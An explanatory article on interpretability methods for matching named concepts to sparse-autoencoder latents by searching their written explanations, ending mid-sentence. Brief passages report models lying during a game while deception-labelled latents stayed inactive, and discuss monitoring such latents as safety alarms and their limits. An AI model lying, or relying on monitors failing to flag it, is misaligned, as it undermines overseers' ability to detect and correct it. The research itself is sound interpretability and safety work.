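# Finding named concepts in sparse autoencoders by searching written explanations

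## Sparse dictionaries, written explanations and concept counts

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that researchers use to look inside a language model. It splits the model's internal activity into many units, often hundreds of thousands. Researchers hope that each unit will respond to one recognisable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. A second language model then writes a short explanation of each unit. The quickest way to find out which concepts on a list have their own unit is to search the explanations for the concepts' names. This search can return a unit that doesn't represent the concept because its explanation happens to contain the name, or miss one that does because its explanation uses other words.

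### Activations and latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations, which is typically thousands of numbers long. The activations represent what the model has computed about the token so far, but they are hard to interpret one at a time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that each concept involves many of the numbers and that each number plays a part in many concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can hold more concepts than it has numbers if each concept gets its own direction in the space of activations and the directions are nearly at right angles to one another.

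A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It usually works on one layer, where the activations for a token form a vector $x$, and it has two halves. The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, one for each unit of the SAE:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The weights $w_i$ and $b_i$ come from training, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

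$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for unit $i$, and $c$ is a constant. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and penalises activity in the units, so that only a few are above zero on any one token. Newer designs replace the ReLU with other cut-offs, but the overall structure is the same.

The set of directions is called a sparse dictionary, and each unit is called a latent. A latent fires on a token when its activation on that token is above zero. Many papers call the units "features", but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) prefer "latents" in *Gemma Scope 2* because "feature" also refers to the concepts the language model itself is supposed to represent. The distinction matters for counting because a model may represent a concept for which the dictionary has no latent.

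The dictionaries that McDougall and colleagues released for Google's Gemma 3 models have from about 16,000 to about a million latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents in each fired on a given token. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, which left some 12 million in use.

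### Explanations and concept lists

Reading 12 million latents by hand, at a minute each, would take one person 200,000 hours, or about a century of full-time work. Studies that rely on human inspection typically look at around a hundred latents, according to *DECODE* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures in automatic explanation.

Researchers therefore use a language model, called the explainer, to read texts on which a latent fires and describe what they have in common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these descriptions are typically 10 to 20 tokens long. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million latents of the small model GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Both of the lower estimates come to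 less than a cent per latent.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) call an explanation a hypothesis about the latent's behaviour. They class a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. *DECODE* points out that latents do not come with true explanations to check the written ones against.

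The method also needs a concept list, a set of names fixed in advance to look for in the dictionary. *Position* (2025) defines a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, which is broad enough to include a chemical element, a tone of voice or a type of software bug. Coverage is the share of the listed concepts that the dictionary contains.

People count coverage partly to judge dictionaries. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) lists five criteria that a good dictionary must meet, including completeness, which requires a latent for every meaningful concept. Templeton and colleagues tested coverage on lists of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each, and found that larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. Even their largest dictionary was far from complete, covering only about 60% of the London boroughs,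 although the model could name all of them when asked.

The other motive is safety. If a dictionary has a latent for deception, a researcher could in principle monitor it while the model runs and raise an alarm when it activates. Templeton and colleagues reported latents related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and making biological weapons, and the public demonstration of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) focuses on safety-relevant latents in the largest Gemma 3 model. A dictionary can have millions of latents, so researchers first have to find out whether any of them represent the concepts of interest.

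Neither answer to that question is strong evidence on its own. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) describes a natural mistake in which a researcher reads the label "deception", assumes the latent tracks deception, and relies on it, although the label does not indicate the range of text over which the latent works. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports such a case, in which latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive in most of the transcripts where models lied during a game. A failed search is just as easy to over-interpret. Templeton and colleagues note that a model can specify New York City by combining a latent for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York state, so a dictionary with no latent for the city may still carry the information.

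### Linking a name to a latent

A researcher can find a latent for a concept by searching the text of the explanations or by looking at the latents' activations. The website Neuronpedia, which holds some 50 million latents and other vectors from many models, supports both methods. Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, calls them "Search Explanations", which searches the written labels, and "Search via Inference", which runs a phrase through the model and returns the latents that activate most strongly.

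Careful matching by activations starts from labelled text. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find the right latent for a concept among 131,072, and grades their answers on three kinds of text. For the concept "Portuguese", these are texts in Portuguese, confusable texts such as English passages about Portuguese, and unrelated texts. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept activates the latent more strongly than a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The reference latents for the benchmark's 20 concepts average about 0.99. This method gives direct evidence about what a latent does, but each new concept needs its own positive and confusable texts. Language models can now write these texts, which reduces the effort, but someone still has to check that the labels are right and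 that the confusable texts are the ones that matter.

Matching by explanation takes little effort because it needs no labelled examples. Once the explainer has written its descriptions, each further concept takes only one more text search, and explanations for public dictionaries often exist already. However, the researcher doesn't examine the latent itself, so any error in the explanation carries over into the result. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a latent that picked out Italian concepts with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic explanation was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so searching the explanations for Italy would have missed it.

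### Matches, false matches and misses

A match is a decision, based on a latent's written explanation, that the latent stands for a listed concept. From here on, a latent stands for a concept if it fires on the concept and on little else, and a dictionary contains a concept if it has such a latent. A false match pairs a concept with a latent that does not stand for it. A miss is a concept that the dictionary contains but that gets no match.

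A toy case shows how these combine. The list has four concepts: fox, helium, mortgage and sarcasm. The dictionary has five latents, with the explanations "mentions of Fox News", "chemical elements", "loans secured on a house", "sarcastic remarks" and "words that start sentences". Suppose every explanation is accurate and the researcher's word search ignores endings, so "sarcasm" finds "sarcastic".

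| Concept | What the search returns | What the dictionary has | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox | "mentions of Fox News" | no latent for foxes | false match |
| helium | nothing | no latent for helium in particular | correctly unmatched |
| mortgage | nothing | "loans secured on a house" | miss |
| sarcasm | "sarcastic remarks" | "sarcastic remarks" | correct match |

Of the four concepts, the search finds fox and sarcasm, but the dictionary actually contains mortgage and sarcasm. Both counts are two, so someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the method had worked. The latent identified as "fox" represents a television channel, so a researcher who used it to study the animal concept would be studying the wrong latent.

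The total was right because two errors cancelled out. The count equals the number of listed concepts present in the dictionary, minus the misses, plus the absent concepts that were falsely matched, which here is 2 − 1 + 1. A slightly different list would give a wrong total. Without fox, the search finds one of the three remaining concepts, although the dictionary has two of them. If mortgage is removed instead, the search finds two of three, although the dictionary has only one. The latent for words that start sentences doesn't affect the count, because coverage is a share of the list and that concept isn't on it.

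### How strict the standard should be

Researchers dispute how strictly to read "fires on the concept and on little else". Zhang and Wang say that concepts and latents should ideally match one-to-one. They concede that this depends on how finely concepts are divided, and dictionaries of different sizes do divide them differently. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven more specialised ones in the largest. It is unclear whether the largest dictionary still contains the concept of San Francisco or has eleven narrower concepts in its place.

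Another question is how much of a concept a latent has to catch. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, gives the example of a latent for words that start with S. It might fire on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5% because more specific latents fire on those instead. Most people would probably accept that. In harder cases, a latent can have a good explanation and still miss most of the concept. For *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those on which a latent fires, then checked whether it fired on them too. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The new texts do not seem to be at fault, since human raters judged 79% of a sample that failed to activate the latent to be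 indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it.

Other researchers doubt that one latent is the right unit. *AlignSAE* (2025) measured how an ordinary SAE represented six relations between entities and found each spread over hundreds or thousands of latents, with almost nothing concentrated in any single one. If a concept must have its own latent, that dictionary contains none of the six. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) work with image models and let a small group of latents represent a concept. "Striped belly", for example, may divide into a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies. Groups consistently fit the human labels better than single latents do. Some of any good fit is luck, because a larger dictionary offers more candidates, so Klotz and colleagues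 subtract the score that an untrained SAE gets.

It is practical to stay with single latents here because a search usually considers explanations one at a time, so it is unlikely to find a concept represented only by a group of latents. But the choice of standard affects the true coverage as well as which matches count as correct. If the latent for chemical elements is good enough for helium, the toy dictionary contains three of the four concepts, and the same word search, with the same two matches, now has two misses.

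## How a latent gets its explanation

Every explanation in the toy dictionary was accurate by assumption. In a real dictionary, an explainer writes each one after reading at most a few dozen short excerpts. A later search uses only the text of these explanations, so how researchers pick the excerpts and prompt the explainer affects which concepts the search can find.

Before the method was applied to SAEs, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used it in 2023 to explain individual neurons of GPT-2 with GPT-4, a much larger language model. GPT-4 was given texts on which a neuron was active, wrote a short explanation, and then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*). One short explanation rarely fits a neuron, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things,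 so researchers turned to SAE latents instead. EleutherAI adapted the method to latents in an open pipeline released in July 2024.

### From a corpus to one stored sentence

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, study a different problem with SAEs and use explanations only as a tool, so their procedure is an example of the method in routine use. They first run about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through the language model and the SAE, and record where each latent fires and how strongly.

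Next, for each latent, they choose up to ten excerpts in which its activation is highest. They also rank all its nonzero activations from weakest to strongest, divide the ranking into four equal parts (quartiles), and take up to five excerpts from each. The explainer gets at most 30 excerpts. Each contains a token on which the latent fires and up to 32 tokens before it, so the explainer cannot detect a pattern that depends on later words or on text further back.

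The prompt must also identify the tokens the latent fires on. EleutherAI's pipeline puts double angle brackets around them, as in "and he was <<over the moon>> to find". Paulo and colleagues also list the activation strengths after each excerpt.

Delisle and Tan then prompt the explainer for one sentence and cut it off at 120 tokens. Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer to describe what the examples have in common, to keep it short, and not to list several possible interpretations or focus on giving examples of the important tokens. These instructions make the explanations easier to read, but they can also remove the names that a search needs. For a latent that fires on "helium", "neon" and "argon", the explainer might well write "names of gases", and a word search for "helium" would miss the latent.

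The prompt's worked example illustrates the opposite risk. Its three excerpts contain the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and its sample explanation is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". If a real latent for idioms had this explanation, a researcher searching for "positive sentiment" would get that latent as a candidate.

The last step is to store the sentence beside the latent's number. When someone searches Neuronpedia by explanation, the site compares the query with this stored text, so a fact that appears in the excerpts but not in the sentence has no effect on the result.

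Delisle and Tan also test their explanations, using two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each model writes explanations, and the other uses them to predict whether a latent fires on new excerpts. For randomly chosen latents in ordinary SAEs, average AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 across eight language models when Qwen wrote the explanations, and from 0.70 to 0.79 when Mistral did. Qwen's explanations scored higher for all eight, but the grader changed along with the writer, so this doesn't show that Qwen is the better explainer.

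### Strong activations or the whole range

The choice of excerpts can change an explanation substantially. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations based only on a latent's strongest activations with those based on a random sample of all its activations. For one latent, the strongest excerpts led to an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The random sample led to an explanation that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The second explanation was more accurate, allowing a judge to tell correctly whether the latent fired on an excerpt 93% of the time, compared with 74% for the first. A search for "buffer" would probably return the latent in both cases, but the researcher would learn only from the second explanation that it also fires on other things.

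For another latent, the wider sample led to a worse explanation. The explainer correctly identified descriptions of food, often leftovers, when it was given the strongest excerpts. With the random sample, it wrote about tokens near prepositions and articles, and the judge's accuracy fell from 89% to 54%, which is close to guessing. A search for "food" or "leftovers" would miss this latent if only the second explanation were stored.

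Explanations written from the strongest activations are generally more specific, but they describe the weaker activations poorly. Explanations written from the whole range cover more of what the latent does, but are sometimes too vague to be useful. In a search, explanations from the strongest activations mostly risk false matches, because the name fits only part of the latent's behaviour. Explanations from the whole range risk both misses and matches to vague text. Delisle and Tan use a mixture as a compromise, but it still favours strong activations. In a full set of 30 excerpts, the top ten and the five from the highest quartile make up half of the sample, although that quartile contains only a quarter of the latent's activations.

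The best-known dispute about this concerns a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that Templeton and colleagues named after the Golden Gate Bridge. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on their paper, accepts that the latent represents the bridge when its activation is very high. But it argues that the median text that activates the latent is irrelevant to the bridge, according to Anthropic's own scoring. It estimates, by eye from a graph, that the name fits less than 10% of the activations.

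One reply to the notes is that each activation should be weighted by its strength, because removing strong activations harms the model's predictions more. For example, suppose a latent fires 1,000 times, with 100 firings at strength 10 on the bridge and 900 at strength 0.5 on other things. The bridge accounts for only 10% of the firings but 69% of the total activation (1,000 of 1,450 units).

A match between this latent and "Golden Gate Bridge" would be false under the earlier standard, which requires a latent to fire on the concept and on little else. The researcher could reasonably make the match correct by ignoring activations below some cut-off, but could not tell from the explanation alone that a cut-off is needed or where it should be. The notes illustrate the practical problem with an alarm based on a latent for code errors. With a low cut-off, the alarm would go off on many things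 that are not errors, and with a high one it would miss some real errors.

### What the corpus leaves out

A latent that never fires on the corpus has no excerpts, so this method gives it no explanation and the search cannot find it. Half a million tokens is enough for the dictionaries that Delisle and Tan explain, which have at most about 16,000 latents. A latent has to fire about once every 17,000 tokens to supply 30 separate excerpts from a corpus of that size. Many latents for rare concepts in a million-latent dictionary would fire less often than that.

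Even a much larger corpus can fail to activate some latents. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, through a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of the latents in a layer never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With text closer to the model's training data, only 1% never fired. Using longer passages of the original text reduced the share that never fired from 15% to 5%. A researcher who finds no latent for a rare concept should therefore check what text the explainer was given before concluding that the dictionary lacks one.

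Among latents that fire, the choice of corpus hardly changes the average quality of the explanations, but it can greatly change an individual latent's score. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the corpus, the random draw of excerpts, the explainer and the wording of the explanation, one at a time. They measured how much of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between latents, on a scale where 1 means all of it. For detection scoring, in which a judge predicts from the explanation which texts activate the latent, the result was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other when they redrew the excerpts, compared with 0.82 and 0.93 when they reworded the explanations.

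Scores may be a poor way to discard badly explained latents before a search, because the ten or twenty highest-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with those on another only about as much as chance would predict. Rewording an explanation also hardly changes its score, so a high score is no evidence that the explanation uses the same word as the concept list. The texts of the explanations stayed similar across all the conditions, but van der Ben and colleagues measured similarity over whole explanations. Two explanations can be very similar overall while only one contains the name the researcher is looking for.

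### Number of excerpts, explainer and length

Paulo and colleagues also tested several settings separately on more than 500 latents. Their detection score is the judge's accuracy on 100 excerpts where the latent fires and 100 where it does not, so guessing gives about 0.5.

| Setting varied | Choice | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Source of excerpts | strongest activations | 0.72 |
| | spread evenly over the range | 0.74 |
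| Number of excerpts | 10 | 0.71 |
| | 20 | 0.72 |
| | 40 | 0.74 |
| | 60 | 0.73 |
| Explainer | Llama 8B | 0.70 |
| | Llama 70B | 0.74 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 |
| | a human | 0.74 |
| None | explanation of a random other latent | 0.51 |

Showing the explainer more excerpts helps up to about 40, and using a larger explainer helps up to about human level. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help, and EleutherAI had earlier found that this made models focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer explanations. Scores vary much more between latents than between these settings. With 40 excerpts and Llama 70B, the middle half of the latents scored from 0.63 to 0.85. Better settings will improve a search a little on average, but they won't produce good explanations for the latents that are hard to explain. These explainers date from 2024, and current models may do better.

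Another option is to train an explainer specifically for the task. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes one that learns from the activations its explanations produce, and gives two cases where it corrected a Neuronpedia label. The first label described instructions for web development, but texts written to fit it did not activate the latent, which responds to the programming language Dart. Searching the labels would have missed this latent for "Dart" and wrongly returned it for "web development". The second label was third-person singular verbs, but the latent responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. These examples were chosen to show the method at its best, so they do not indicate how common such errors are.

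Neuronpedia uses more than one explainer model. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini so that their explanations would be consistent with those on the site. Lin and Chanin's Neuronpedia blog post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) shows a label generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Different models and prompts tend to produce different wording, so a query that works well for one dictionary may work less well for another.

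There is less evidence on how long an explanation should be. Paulo and colleagues think shorter explanations are generally more useful, but their scores do not take length into account. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer ones do better when a language model has to write texts that activate the latent, because the model has more details to try. Longer explanations probably help a search too, since they are more likely to include the concept's name, but they are also more likely to name things that the latent only sometimes responds to.

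Explanations cost little to write but more to test. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that a million explanations would cost $160 with GPT-4o mini or $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Paulo and colleagues later estimated $200 for a million explanations based on 40 excerpts each. Detection scoring with 100 excerpts per latent and Llama 70B as the judge costs about $5,900 per million latents, nearly thirty times the $200 estimate for writing the explanations. Lin and Chanin still describe explanations from the most capable models as potentially expensive, and scoring as more expensive again, though they give no newer prices.

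### Explanations based on what the model writes

The explanations so far describe the text on which a latent fires. A latent also affects what the model writes next, and this effect does not always match the text it fires on. EleutherAI found a latent in the small model Pythia that fires on function words and punctuation with no obvious pattern, but makes the model more likely to write "her" and "she".

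Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of explaining latents by their outputs. The cheaper one needs only the latent's direction $d_i$:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

LayerNorm rescales the model's final activations, and $W_U$ is the matrix that then turns them into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The explainer reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and describes what they have in common. The other method sets the latent to a high activation while the model reads 32 random passages, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

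Explanations written from excerpts were usually better for predicting which texts activate a latent, and explanations written from outputs were better for predicting what happens when a researcher turns the latent up. Combining the sources generally gave the best results on both tests. In a manual comparison of 100 latents, excerpts and output tokens led to similar explanations for 41. For 23, the output explanation was more general than the excerpt explanation. For another 23, the two explanations described different but compatible aspects of the latent, and for 13 they had no clear relation.

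Output explanations can mislead a search for concepts that activate latents. One latent fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and makes the model more likely to write about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A search for "war" in output explanations would find this latent, although it does not fire on war in general. It may still suit someone who wants to make a model write about war. The more general explanations also increase the risk of overly broad matches.

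These methods can also explain latents that never fire on the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents of Gemma 2 2B that appeared to be dead on Neuronpedia, and used the output tokens and explanations to write prompts that might activate them. They succeeded with 62% of the latents from one part of the model and 9% from another. However, for 73% of the latents they activated, the successful prompt was just a start-of-text marker followed by a single token, which is weak evidence that the latent represents a concept in ordinary writing.

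### Explanations from the latent's direction

A newer approach trains a language model to turn a vector directly into words. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a latent's direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model while the model reads a fixed prompt, and trains the later layers to produce the latent's explanation. The training examples are Neuronpedia explanations that passed a quality filter. The trained model can explain a new latent without a corpus or excerpts.

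With the largest model and 48,000 training examples, the new explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's, according to a judge, for 52% of the test latents that met the same quality standard and 56% of those that met a stricter one. Agreement was much lower in the later layers. The new explanations that disagreed are not necessarily wrong, since Neuronpedia's may be wrong instead. But the result suggests that switching methods could substantially change what a search returns, even for latents whose original explanations looked good.

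Anthropic's natural language autoencoders learn to do something similar without example explanations. One model, the verbalizer, puts an activation vector into words, and a second model is trained to recover the vector from those words. Lin and Chanin gave the verbalizer the directions of SAE latents instead of ordinary activations, and got reasonable explanations for some of them. They call the experiment "super unscientific" and do not know why it works. The method could be cheaper than using a top model as the explainer, and it avoids decisions about prompts and excerpts. But the output of natural language autoencoders is sometimes made up. It also reads less like a description of what some texts have in common, so its vocabulary may differ from that of other explanations.

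A later experiment with 40 latents from Gemma 3 27B used the verbalizer differently. The verbalizer described the model's activations on each latent's five strongest excerpts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised those descriptions as a label. For comparison, Claude also wrote labels directly from the excerpts. Both kinds of label scored close to chance when another model used them to predict where the latents fired.

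The experimenter doubted that the tests were fair, because the labels came from the five strongest excerpts but were tested on the next ten, which often had little to do with the first five. For example, one latent's top three excerpts were about selling on the website Redbubble. Claude's label from the excerpts named Redbubble, and its label from the verbalizer's descriptions was about e-commerce guides in general. Further down the list, the latent also fired on software release notes and an article about an Indian bandit, which neither label covers. The experimenter also argued that such tests only measure how well a label fits the texts that activate a latent, whereas the verbalizer describes what the model has computed by that layer, which may be quite different from the text itself.

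## Choosing the concepts and searching the explanations

Once most latents have explanations, a researcher can search the explanations for a list of named concepts. The result depends heavily on which concepts are on the list, since a dictionary with latents for most common animals may have very few for dog breeds. It also depends on how the search matches names to explanations.

### Where the list comes from

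*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, by Yan, Liu and colleagues, describes SAE Semantic Explorer, a 2025 tool for browsing latents by concept. The concepts come from two lists. THINGSplus, a human-compiled list, has 1,448 concepts in 53 categories, including pandas under mammals and breadsticks under foods. The other list, Subjects, comes from a language model and has 1,683 concepts from eight academic disciplines, including algebra, geometry and calculus under mathematics.

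An advantage of an existing list like THINGSplus is that its compilers did not have a particular dictionary in mind. But it consists of physical things, so it is little help in measuring how well a dictionary covers emotions, grammar or computer code. Many latents respond to things that no such list would include. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, mapped the explanations of 36,864 latents from the small model SmolLM2 and found clusters about punctuation and about interface symbols such as arrows and bullets.

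Language models can write a list for any subject, but they tend to repeat themselves. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, describes a typical procedure. The prompt contains the name of an image class, the concepts collected so far, and an instruction to write about ten new concepts of one to three words each. The software then deletes repeated names, but different names for the same thing may well remain.

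Researchers can also write the entries by hand. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used latents to search collections of text, and wrote 30 to 50 queries for each. The queries are whole sentences about properties such as a story being set in an oppressive world, or a model admitting that it lacks information. A sentence is more precise than a name, but writing 1,448 of them would take a long time.

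### Granularity and overlap

Coverage can change greatly with how broad the entries are. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for desserts in general and one for chocolate cake. Coverage is 100% if the only entry on the list is "dessert", but 10% if the list instead has ten individual desserts, including chocolate cake. Similarly, the 1,683 concepts in Subjects are much harder to cover than the eight disciplines they belong to would be. Coverage figures are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same list.

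Overlapping entries can also cause one latent to be counted several times. A latent with the explanation "cakes and other desserts" could match "cake", "dessert" and "baked goods". Yan and colleagues found that some latents for food also appeared under breakfast and dessert. The overlap is harmless if the researcher reports broad and narrow entries separately, but it makes a single total hard to interpret.

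Software can help find overlaps by comparing every pair of names on the list. For 1,448 names, that is about a million pairs, which a computer can compare quickly. Marcílio-Jr and Eler suggest the same kind of comparison for filtering out duplicate explanations. A person still has to check the closest pairs, since the software may give "violin" and "viola" as high a similarity score as "sofa" and "couch".

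### Words with several senses

Some names need more than one entry because they have several meanings. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "interest", which can mean a charge on a loan, a hobby or a state of attention. If the list has only the word "interest", a latent for any of these meanings could count as a match, and two researchers could disagree about the result without either making a mistake.

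The usual remedies for ambiguous words are to add a category or a short definition, or to list each sense separately. THINGSplus already has categories, but as Yan and colleagues describe their tool, the search compares only the concept with the explanations and uses the categories to group the results. Their search for "fox" returned latents for Fox News, although they took the word from a list of physical things.

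Adding the category to the query would probably help, but it also favors explanations of related concepts. "Fox, a wild mammal" is closer in meaning to explanations about foxes than to those about television, but it is also closer to explanations about wolves, badgers and mammals in general. The researcher can instead give a definition to whoever judges the results, so that the search stays broad and the judge applies the right sense. In either case, the researcher should choose the sense before looking at the results, because it is easy to decide afterwards that the sense found was the one intended.

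### Lists taken from the explanations

If the list is built from the explanations themselves, for example by having a language model extract the main concept from each, it will contain only concepts that the dictionary appears to have, in the explainer's own words.

For the toy dictionary with five latents, this list would be "Fox News", "chemical elements", "loans secured on a house", "sarcastic remarks" and "words that start sentences". A word search would find all five, so the result would be full coverage. The list would not include "mortgage", the search term that missed the home-loan latent earlier, or "helium", which has no latent of its own. Any dictionary would score 100%, however poor it was, so the score would not measure coverage.

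Milder forms of the problem are harder to notice. If the same language model writes both the list and the explanations, it will probably favour the same words in both. Jiang and colleagues prompt a language model to turn a user's goal into search phrases that could plausibly describe what activates a latent. This makes sense for finding useful latents, but when measuring coverage it would hide some of the differences in wording that the researcher needs to know about.

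Editing the list after a search has a similar effect. If a researcher rewords only the entries that found nothing, the count can rise but not fall. Any rewording should follow a fixed rule and apply to the whole list.

### Searching for words

In a word search, the researcher supplies a name, perhaps with some variants, and gets every explanation that contains any of them. The results have no natural order, because an explanation either contains the word or does not. The method is fast, needs no other model, and returns the same results every time.

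Jiang and colleagues used keywords to check another method. They added ten artificial texts, such as Croatian passages full of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones, and tested whether the method would identify latents for the two properties as an unusual pair. They counted a latent as relevant to Croatian if its label contained "croatian", "russian" or "slavic". For other properties they used word stems such as "politic" and "communis", which match words with different endings.

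Stems also cause errors. A search for strings of letters would find the keyword "formal" in "informal" and the keyword "sport" in "transport". Matching whole words avoids these errors, but it misses the different endings that the stems were meant to catch.

Long explanations cause another kind of error because they often mention words only as examples. One explanation in the SmolLM2 dictionary describes short tokens that look like identifiers, such as file extensions, and includes "eyes, dry, nasal" among its examples. A word search for "eyes" would return this latent, although nothing in the explanation suggests that it represents eyes.

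When a word search finds nothing, it is hard to know why. Jiang and colleagues repeated their test on a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B and recovered none of the pairs. They thought the dictionary probably lacked the relevant latents, noting that no label contained "Croatian" or "Slavic". They may be right, but the search would also have missed a relevant latent labelled "text in Central European languages".

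Some latents may also have no explanation. Jiang and colleagues' main dictionary, from the company Goodfire, has 65,536 latents, but they found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest this may be because Goodfire removed many latents for harmful content. If so, a search for concepts related to weapons or abuse could fail because of what Goodfire chose to publish. Researchers searching for safety-relevant concepts should check how many latents have explanations and whether anyone filtered them.

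### Searching by meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The researcher embeds every explanation once and then embeds each concept as a query. If $q$ is the vector for the concept and $e_i$ is the vector for the explanation of latent $i$, their cosine similarity is

$$s(q, e_i) = \frac{q \cdot e_i}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert}$$

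The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. The search ranks the explanations by similarity, so "loans secured on a house" can appear near the top for "mortgage" even though it doesn't contain that word.

The researcher then has to decide how many of the ranked explanations to keep. A top-k cut keeps a fixed number, such as the ten most similar. It returns explanations even for a concept that the dictionary lacks, so it can supply candidates but can't show that a concept is present. A similarity threshold keeps every explanation above a fixed score, which may be none or several hundred.

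High similarity between two texts shows that they are about related things, but not that they describe the same thing. One of Jiang and colleagues' queries was for brief responses, and the top latent was labeled "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses". Another was for data from natural, uncontrolled settings, and the top label was "Artificial or controlled environments versus natural/real-world conditions". Both labels are on the right topic, but the first describes requests for brevity rather than brief responses, and the second also covers artificial or controlled settings.

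Neuronpedia searches its explanations in this way. Users can restrict a search to one release, model or source, which is essential for counting coverage because the best match might otherwise come from another model's dictionary. For some dictionaries, the site doesn't offer search by activations as an alternative. For example, users could not run new text through the model on the page for Chanin's *Olmo 3 7B SAE*, a dictionary for an open model.

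An April 2026 copy of Neuronpedia's README on Ecosyste.ms indicates that anyone hosting their own version of the site needs an OpenAI API key to search explanations. The site therefore probably uses an OpenAI embedding model, but this requirement does not show which one. The model matters because a similarity of 0.5 can mean different things in different models. A researcher who reports a count from Neuronpedia should save the scores and the search date in case the site later changes its model.

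### The number of comparisons

The dictionaries in SAE Semantic Explorer have about 65,000 latents for each of 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. If each has exactly 65,536, the number of pairs for THINGSplus is

$$1{,}448 \times 65{,}536 \times 26 \approx 2.5 \text{ billion.}$$

The Subjects list adds another 2.9 billion pairs. A language model could read each pair and decide whether the explanation names the concept, but even at a hundredth of a cent per pair, this would cost about $250,000 for THINGSplus alone. Putting the whole concept list in one prompt with each explanation would reduce the cost, but it would still take 1.7 million prompts, and the model would have to check 1,448 names in each.

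The embedding model processes each of the 1.7 million explanations and 1,448 concepts once, instead of processing every pair. Comparing all 2.5 billion pairs then takes about 7.6 trillion multiplications with vectors of 3,072 numbers, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

A language model can then read a short list of candidates. Reading the ten most similar explanations for each concept in each layer would mean 376,480 pairs and cost about $38 at the same price. However, this list would leave out any correct latent that ranks below tenth. Keeping the top 100 would reduce that risk and raise the cost to about $380, which most research groups could still afford.

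### SAE Semantic Explorer

The tool starts with a dictionary, its explanations from Neuronpedia and a concept list with categories. For each concept and each layer, it uses Neuronpedia's search to retrieve latents, and by default it keeps those whose explanations have a similarity above 0.5. A bar chart then shows how many concepts the tool has discovered in each layer. In effect, a concept counts as discovered if at least one explanation in that layer passes the threshold:

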